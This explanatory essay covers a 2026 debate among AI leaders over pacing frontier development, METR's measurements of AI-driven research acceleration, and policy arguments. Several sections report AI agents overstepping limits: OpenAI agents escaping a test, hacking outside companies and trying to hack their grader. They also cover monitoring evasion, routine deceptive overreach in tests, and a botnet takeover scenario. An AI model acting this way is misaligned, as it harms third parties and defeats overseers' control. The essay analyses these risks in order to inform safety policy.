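# Why leaders of AI developers disagree about slowing down or speeding up

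## The dispute among AI developers over pace

In the second half of 2026, the heads of the companies building the most advanced AI disagreed publicly about whether to slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted the industry to slow down together. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that each company should choose its own pace, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown. They drew these conclusions from the same events. Over the summer, AI systems had begun doing a larger share of the work of building their successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) had broken out of a test and hacked into other companies.

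OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, are the two strongest developers and each other's main rival. Altman runs OpenAI with its president, Greg Brockman, and Jakub Pachocki is its chief scientist. Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela. Sundar Pichai is Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis heads its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Elon Musk controls xAI, which some news reports call SpaceXAI. Zuckerberg's Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched an AI agent called Muse in September 2026. Nvidia mainly sells the chips on which the others train their models, yet Huang signs industry commitments alongside his customers. Musk also supplies a competitor. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer for his data-centre capacity.

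A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Capabilities are what a model can do. Alignment is the work of making a model's goals and behaviour match what people intend. A highly capable model can still be poorly aligned, as when an agent skilled enough to break into a website does so to raise its test score. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, so each advance helps produce the next.

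Pacing means continuing to train models but advancing capabilities more slowly than a company could, so that safety work keeps up. A company can pace on its own. In a coordinated slowdown, several companies or countries pace together under shared limits. In a pause, training stops. The term can refer to one company suspending a single training run for a few weeks or to a whole industry stopping at once. The case for coordination starts from race dynamics, the pressure on competitors to take risks that none would take if the others held back.

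### From the 2023 pause letter to November 2026

In an earlier round of the argument, in 2023, Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter to all AI laboratories. They asked for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Amodei and Altman did not sign, according to The Indian Express. Altman complained at the time that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported. AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future threats rather than the misuse of AI already under way.

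Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. He argues that nobody could say what to do with the extra time, because the models of that period were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a serious way, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. This is a fair point about laboratory research but less convincing about institutions, since governments and companies could have spent six months working out how to slow down if they ever had to, without needing a powerful model to study.

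Three years later, employees of the same companies asked for this kind of preparation. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Soon afterwards Altman, until then a leading advocate of acceleration, said on a podcast that developers might have to pace their work so that society could "harden" itself against new capabilities. On 28 July, AI workers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories included Amodei and Pachocki. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories. The programmer Simon Willison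 later counted 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. OpenAI similarly said in its statement on the letter that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

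On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had thought the more cautious of the two. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), adding that both were "gambling with our lives". He put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. That estimate is a personal judgement, and his warning is testimony about how people inside the companies see the danger, but within days the warning brought the subject to Congress and to a wide public.

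In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower improvement of capabilities now and set out three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states, above all China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis endorsed the direction but said the details needed work.

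Opponents of a slowdown replied on 15 September. Zuckerberg wrote on X that each company has the duty and the incentive to make its models safe through its own decisions. Huang spoke that day at Dreamforce, a Salesforce conference where Amodei had appeared earlier. He said companies should pause if they find a product unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins".

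Two weeks later, on 29 September, Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Huang all signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page promise of internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The four measures listed in NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) concern how a company checks its own work, and none of them limits how fast it may develop AI, so Huang and Zuckerberg could sign without conceding anything to Amodei.

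The two companies that favour a slowdown published more specific proposals on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, which developers could raise as safety methods improve. Their statement built on a 22 November essay in which Pachocki asked for shared measures of AI progress.

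### Three conclusions

Amodei and Altman favour a coordinated slowdown, though they disagree about how much of it must wait for governments. Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will require government support. Altman wrote in mid-September that companies could begin without new legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. He thought governments were most clearly needed in dealings between countries, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

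Musk's support is harder to interpret. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would slow releases, which is not what Amodei is asking for. Recursive self-improvement happens inside a company, on models that the public may never have used, so delaying their release would not affect it.

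Zuckerberg favors a self-set pace, with each company deciding when to delay and no agreement among rivals. Supporters of the remaining position, faster development, consider slowing down the greater danger, usually because a rival would take the lead. Among those quoted here, Trump states this most plainly, with China as the rival. Huang supports a similar policy for a different reason. He told the Dreamforce audience that the choice between speed and safety is a false one. If he is right, a general slowdown would have large drawbacks and make products little safer. He also accepts pausing an unsafe product, which puts him close to Zuckerberg.

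Press coverage often sorted all these people into two camps, which misrepresented both sides. Quiroz-Gutierrez, for instance, wrote of leaders "drawing lines in the sand" and of Zuckerberg choosing a side against the "AI safety hawks". The advocates of a slowdown do not want to stop AI development. Amodei wrote in his first essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in his second that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that it could build AI safely. Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei rejected the 2023 letter and still does, so readers who took his September essay for a revival of it were mistaken.

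Zuckerberg does not oppose delay. He wrote that every laboratory should "move at the pace required to train its models safely", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI* (2026), and said that Meta had held back Muse for several months to work on safety and security. According to Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026), he supports independent evaluators and wants more of them, and more kinds. He also shares some of Amodei's unease about recursive self-improvement, and urged companies to use most of their computing power to serve people instead of racing towards it.

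He rejects an agreement among developers. He wrote that Meta had delayed Muse without first asking its rivals to do the same. As a criticism of Amodei, this is only partly right. Anthropic had already committed to embedded evaluators on its own, though Amodei did propose that the industry adopt limits on the rate of progress together. The Muse delay is also an imperfect example, because Muse is a product, and a company can postpone a product while it continues to train more capable models.

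### The questions that divide them

Part of the disagreement is about how fast AI is progressing and why. Amodei holds that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build AI, and that this is starting to happen across the industry. Altman also wrote that progress had accelerated. Zuckerberg did not dispute the speed in his post, but he described recursive self-improvement as a use of computing power that a company can decline. Amodei describes it as a process already under way that companies must restrain. If ordinary commercial development now leads to self-improvement, declining it will be harder than Zuckerberg suggests.

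Amodei and Zuckerberg also judge the danger differently. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Zuckerberg sees misalignment mainly as a defect that customers notice. He says, "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," and adds that companies face liability for the harm they cause. Customers can punish a fault that appears in daily use, and courts can award damages after an accident, but neither offers much protection if the first serious failure is a catastrophe or happens during training, before there are any customers.

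The dispute also concerns what rivals would do. Amodei argues that a coordinated strategy would buy time for safety work without companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. Trump expects the opposite. Altman conceded that pacing has a downside, but wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". The rivals include companies that have not signed any agreement. In July 2026, Inc. Russia described the Chinese model Kimi K3 as a new source of pressure on the leading American laboratories. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run its trained parameters.

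Even developers who want an agreement doubt that they can make one hold. Altman said in July that the difficulty had been finding a mechanism that would neither let the largest developers use regulation to shut out competitors nor look like collusion among them. Amodei asks that any deal with China either have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that a breach would not be a mortal military threat. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman has also walked OpenAI's employees through three proposals the industry has discussed. It predicts that the company will soon find out how hard it is to get all frontier developers to agree on how to pace together. Zuckerberg's approach avoids this difficulty because a company can slow down alone without anyone else's agreement, but it relies on each company holding back while its competitors press ahead.

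## The evidence that progress is accelerating and that AI agents misbehave

In September, Amodei said he wanted to slow down because AI was playing a growing part in its own development and because of the July incident involving OpenAI's agents. At the time, people outside the companies could verify little about either. Since then, an outside organisation has examined Anthropic's internal records, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each published figures on how much of their research AI now does.

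### METR's study of Anthropic

Model Evaluation and Threat Research, or METR, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models and reviews companies' safety claims. It accepts no payment for this work, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to their models and credits to run them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

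Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, staff surveys, counts of code written, and about 15 interviews with key employees. This list comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which quotes the study at length. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked to test the unreleased models itself nor got to do so. METR therefore relied on records and testimony, and an error in Anthropic's test scores would have affected the study's result.

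METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Most of the staff who worked on the project hold this view, but METR acknowledged considerable uncertainty and disagreement within the team.

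The evidence that outsiders can see comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, devised by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, which is higher for models that pass harder tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, the past year's gains would have taken about two years.

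That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. The index also has no natural unit, so an analyst has to decide how much harder one test is than another before saying that a model improved as much this year as in the previous two. When METR varied its assumption about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

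Unreleased models made a large difference to the result. Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the technical document for the Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR reached a higher figure because it included newer models. Three of those newer models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The unreleased models also made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could still have argued that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Investors and officials who follow only product launches therefore have weaker evidence of acceleration than the companies' own staff.

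The restriction to well-specified tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade, matters as much as the range. One example is repairing software until it passes a set of tests. METR said the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Choosing which line of research to pursue is a messy task, and a company can complete many more experiments without getting better at making that choice. METR may also have overestimated the change if Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow. But its estimate could instead be too low, because the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' practical effects and some growth rates had recently risen further.

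### How much of the gain comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's speed-up did not come from the most familiar source, faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise wrote in December that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent gains. Infobae reported METR's subjective estimate that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. If the old rate of progress is 1 and the new rate is 2, a simple reading is that Anthropic's rate would be about 1.2 without AI's help.

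The 80 per cent figure is much less certain than the doubling. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR believes that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI became the main factor later.

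For now, AI mostly assists researchers. Chan and Huamani wrote that METR understood AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. They added that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon. Full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, would be a further step.

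Anthropic's employees report a far larger effect. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR had already objected to the company's use of a staff survey because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR's own survey of 349 technical workers found a median self-reported gain in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times, and METR doubted even that. Developers have misjudged these effects before. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) revisited its trials of AI tools for programmers. The tools of early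 2025 had slowed experienced developers down, while newer ones appeared to help.

A twelvefold gain for individuals could be compatible with a doubling for the company, because the work that AI does not speed up would limit the overall pace. If AI made half of a project instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, the project would finish only twice as fast. A twelvefold gain on 55 per cent of the work has about the same effect. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay that predates METR's study, applies similar reasoning to a smaller gain. It estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast raise the overall pace of AI progress by only 15 to 20 per cent, because engineering is one part of research labour, experiments also need computing power, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data.

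METR looked for such bottlenecks and found no significant evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would block further progress in the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind it. Outsiders therefore have little evidence about whether the acceleration will reinforce itself or level off at about twice the old rate, which is the question that matters most to Amodei's argument.

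*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running page of short posts, offers a different explanation for the doubling. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and which developers train by rewarding correct answers. OpenAI's scores on the public Epoch index then began to rise about twice as fast. Nobody credited AI agents with that change, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's scores did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a similar amount, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

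This fits the public scores well and is compatible with METR's belief that other causes mattered in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's judgement about October 2026, which rests partly on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see. New models should help decide between the two. Anthropic's scores should keep rising at a steady rate if it was catching up on reasoning, but the scores should accelerate again if AI is becoming steadily better at research.

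### The redactions and Anthropic's August report

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR warned that the public must now rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

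Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted this criticism in part. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the redactions made its work harder to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. This argument is reasonable, since publishing a method for faster AI research would be dangerous for the same reason that faster research is. But both reasons favour secrecy, so outsiders cannot tell which one led to any particular redaction.

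In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. According to Brinsa, who compared this with the private version that METR read, the company's central estimate there was just under a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", ETV Bharat reported.

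The difference mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety rules include a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the later evidence showed that the company had passed the "dramatic acceleration" mark.

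Anthropic deserves credit for letting outsiders find this. No other developer has opened comparable records on this question, and METR could not have made the comparison without the private report. The episode is still awkward for a company that asks others to pace themselves. It also shows a problem with Zuckerberg's self-set pace, because a company that measures its own progress and writes its own thresholds has considerable freedom to decide that it has not reached them.

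### Figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Epoch AI

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic measured AI's role more directly. It estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so they depend on what counts as leading a piece of work and on whether models rate other models' contributions fairly. The estimate also treats all work as equally valuable. Claude could lead a quarter of the work but contribute far less than a quarter of the progress if people still make the most important decisions.

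Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI quoted by Mowshowitz, extended the trend from its rise of 1 to 26 per cent in six months. He calculated that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. But companies usually automate the easiest work first, and the remaining tasks may be the ones that need the judgement METR could not measure.

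OpenAI instead measured the share of tasks its agents completed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November, the company estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of tasks writing the code that serves models to users.

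These are real tasks from working researchers, which makes them more informative than a benchmark in one respect. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over. If they learn which ones suit an agent and give it mostly those, the success rate will rise even if the agent has not improved. If they start handing over harder tasks, the rate will understate the improvement. When an agent fails at more than half of its tasks, someone also has to spend time finding out which ones, and the success rate does not account for how much that reduces the gain.

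Epoch AI's index doesn't rely on companies to grade their own models. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best public score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the previous record held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That gain equals a little more than four months of progress at the earlier rate, and Epoch judged that the new model had beaten the trend. OpenAI's next model roughly tied it about a week later. Two strong releases in a month are consistent with faster progress but too few to establish a new rate, and the index has no scores for models that companies haven't released.

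METR has also long compared models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would need. GPT-4 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2023. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, managed tasks of about 12 hours, four times as long as those GPT-5 managed the previous August, according to figures collected by the newsletter Understanding AI. Two doublings in six months is much faster than the seven-month doubling time METR originally found, though the newsletter cautioned that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. Such tests become less reliable as models improve, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them and paying people to attempt those tasks is expensive. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that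 public models' research abilities were advancing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

All these measurements indicate rapid progress, and several indicate that it has sped up. But most of them depend on tasks whose results someone can check, so their agreement is limited evidence about open-ended research, where progress could be much slower.

### The Hugging Face incident

Amodei's other reason for slowing down was the July break-out by OpenAI's agents. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. METR published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration on 26 August, and its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident a month later, according to METR's *Updates*.

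Citing METR's investigation, Amodei described a swarm of agents that acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. They also tried to hack the system that graded their performance. He said nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

The description of devotion refers to the agents' behavior and need not imply anything like human loyalty. Their attempt on the grader suggests a more ordinary explanation, that training had rewarded them for high scores and they pursued a high score by any available means. This would fit METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), in which METR had already found elsewhere that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, some egregious, to complete the task or appear to. Outside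 artificial tests, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

The scale and coordination of the agents' misbehavior in July were new. An agent that cheats alone on a coding test causes a false result, but agents that cooperate can divide the work and continue when one of them fails. In this case, they harmed companies that had no part in the test.

Many people could reasonably read the incident as one company's operational failure. OpenAI had put capable agents in an environment that did not contain them, and engineers know how to build stronger barriers and watch agents more closely. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and discovered several new ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (the stage of training that rewards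 successful behaviour) when their work began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. On this view, other companies should check their own containment, but the incident offers little reason to slow the whole industry. This reading also supports Zuckerberg's belief that each developer can find and fix its own faults.

Amodei rejects this reading. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which investigated incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. He also wrote that every developer should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. METR found overreaching in agents generally, which supports him on the underlying behaviour. Weak monitoring was not unique to OpenAI either, since a METR employee who tested part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems in March discovered several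 new vulnerabilities.

The milder incidents can also support the other side. If agents at several companies had similar tendencies but only OpenAI's caused a serious breach, better containment at the other companies may explain the difference, and a company can improve containment alone. The evidence favours a position between the two. One company can repair a barrier or start monitoring a training run, but no developer has yet shown that it can reliably train capable agents not to overreach. Until one does, safety depends on barriers and monitoring that must work against more capable agents each year.

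### Testing the 6–12 month extrapolation

Extrapolating from this incident, Amodei fears that a botnet could control the entire internet within 6–12 months of his September essay, or between March and September 2027. He assumes a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment, and thinks it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He describes what agents could become capable of, and does not estimate how likely they are to do it.

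His premise about speed now has the best support, though METR's study appeared almost eight weeks after he wrote. If capabilities advance at twice the old rate, 6–12 months will bring the progress that used to take one to two years. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, the same period will bring the progress that used to take between about eight months and three years. Even eight months of progress at the old rate would produce noticeably stronger agents than those of July.

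No measurement connects that amount of progress to control of the internet. Gains on benchmarks may carry over unusually well to some parts of hacking, because a break-in either works or fails. Holding millions of computers is a different problem, because their owners, software makers and governments would all try to expel the intruders, and the task would continue for weeks in conditions that nobody could rehearse. Defenders will also have stronger AI by then, which is why Altman wanted time for society to strengthen its defences. Whether attack or defence gains more from the next generation of models is a matter of judgement, and Amodei's essay gives no figures for it.

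The assumption that misalignment will stay at a similar level is also a judgement. METR's evidence that agents routinely overreach makes this plausible, but one incident cannot show whether the tendency is growing or shrinking. The incident gave developers a strong reason to work on misalignment, but more capable agents might become better at hiding it, in which case the absence of further incidents would be weak evidence that it had declined.

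The agents' apparent motive counts against the most extreme version of the scenario. Agents that break into computers to finish a task or raise a score have no obvious reason to keep control of the internet afterwards. They might have a reason if the task were long and open-ended, or if more computers would help them complete it. METR's June finding suggests that nobody had seen this kind of lasting pursuit of power outside artificial tests, although it predates the Hugging Face incident.

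The "entire internet" and the hundreds of billions of dollars are therefore the least supported parts of the forecast, and critics are right to discount them. The practical argument does not depend on them, because a swarm that disabled a large cloud provider or a hospital network for a week would also be a disaster and would need much less additional capability. An observed attack and a measured rate of progress are substantial evidence for this more modest claim, though they do not show when such a disaster might happen.

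### Two forecasts from similar evidence

Specialists disagree widely about where the same developments will lead. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its estimates. The forecasters all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down substantially. They put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already accelerating research at one laboratory.

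The AI researcher Ege Erdil gave much lower odds in a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November. Erdil saw about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of self-improvement, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. Erdil allows a year longer than the AI Futures Project and still gives about half the odds or less, though the two forecasts define their endpoints slightly differently.

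A doubling at Anthropic is compatible with both continued acceleration and a levelling off. Someone who expects each generation of models to automate more of the research will see it as an early stage of further acceleration, and METR's failure to find bottlenecks supports that reading. But the rate could still settle if experiments, computing power or human judgement become the limit, and METR cannot exclude this because it lacks confidence in its conclusion about bottlenecks. Specialists have also underestimated the recent acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, who was surprised that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration either. These underestimates are a reason to take the shorter forecasts seriously, though specialists could overestimate progress next time.

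The executives could still disagree even if they knew exactly how fast AI was advancing. If it is advancing twice as fast as before, a company that delays for six months gives up what used to be a year's progress. For Amodei, that makes each month of delay more valuable, because it holds back twice as much new capability that safety researchers would otherwise have to catch up with. Delay also becomes more harmful in Trump's view, because a rival that kept going would gain twice as much ground. Choosing between these views depends on what rivals would do and what safety researchers could achieve with the extra time, and measurements of capabilities cover neither. A company that wants to know whether its safety work is keeping up would also have to measure how fast that work is advancing.

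## The argument for a coordinated slowdown

Amodei favors slowing down because he thinks capabilities are advancing faster than the work of making models safe, so the danger grows with each generation. A company can respond by doing more safety work, by building stronger models more slowly, or both. He wrote in September that Anthropic had always invested heavily in safety, but that recent months had convinced him this would not be enough unless capabilities also advanced more slowly.

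### Amodei's five premises

Set out in order, his argument has five premises:

1. AI now speeds up its own development, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.
2. Current models are misaligned in ways that have done little damage so far but would do far more in a more capable model.
3. Today's models, unlike those of 2023, are advanced enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong and how to prevent it.
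4. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers spent it on alignment, would therefore greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.
5. Developers who slow down together can gain this time without giving up their commercial position or the United States' lead.

He concludes that developers should coordinate to slow the improvement of their models now. The danger alone would not justify this, because if safety researchers had nothing useful to do with an extra year, the delay would postpone the danger without reducing it, and the public would wait longer for better models.

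METR's study supports the claim that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but Anthropic and OpenAI explain the acceleration differently. Amodei says the main cause across the industry is AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Pachocki attributed OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Figures that OpenAI published in September fit his account. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI's agents succeeded at tasks lasting four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the cases. Researchers also handed very little high-level planning to the agents.

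The cause affects how urgent a slowdown is. If investment drives the acceleration, it will last only as long as the money does, and people will remain in charge of the research. If AI drives it, each advance brings the next one sooner, and delay becomes harmful. Pachocki still recommends slowing down, because he expects the feedback to strengthen. He thinks AI could help discover improvements to pretraining as early as 2027. So the argument can hold even if Amodei is wrong that AI is already the main cause, as long as AI is likely to become the main cause soon.

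Amodei supports the claim about misalignment with incidents, especially the July attack on Hugging Face. Companies other than OpenAI were also affected. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported that Anthropic had found four cases in which its models hacked outside organisations, and that Meta's models had also breached real targets during testing. These cases show that models misbehave, but not why the problem should become harder to handle as capabilities grow.

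Pachocki (2026) offered an explanation in *An Alien Mind*, an essay he published six days before Amodei's. Developers teach a model good behaviour in the situations that training covers and rely on it to extend those lessons to new ones. In July this worked only in part. OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training. More capable models do work that is less like anything in their training, so there are more chances for the lessons not to carry over. Researchers have no satisfactory theory for predicting when this will happen.

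The same essay contains some evidence against Amodei's extrapolation, which assumes that misalignment stays level while capabilities grow. Pachocki considered GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so developers can improve alignment and capabilities at once. But he was not confident that alignment would improve fast enough.

### What developers would do with the time

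Amodei wrote that studying the alignment of 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he wants companies to use a year or two of delay to run their training and safeguards more carefully, work on alignment, test models for longer, and advance interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Amodei also wants the public to have time to decide how society should use AI.

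More careful operations may be the least ambitious item on this list, but they are the most likely to produce results. OpenAI, for example, started monitoring its reinforcement learning runs this year, which required no scientific discovery. Companies under less pressure to launch new models could probably correct many similar faults within months.

Progress on alignment is harder to schedule. Pachocki observed that concrete advances in alignment have so far been closely tied to advances in capabilities. Training models on people's ratings of their answers made early assistants better behaved and more useful, and researchers could monitor models' written reasoning only once models began to reason in writing. If safety advances usually arrive with stronger models, slowing capabilities would also slow safety research, and a year's delay would yield much less than a year's worth of safety progress.

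Amodei can reply that researchers still have a lot to learn from existing models. A developer could train stronger models more slowly while giving more staff and computing power to studying the ones it already has. This is a good reply for the first year or two of a delay, but it weakens as the easier discoveries run out. It also depends on companies using the time as Amodei intends, and a limit on capabilities would not stop them from spending it on cheaper products instead.

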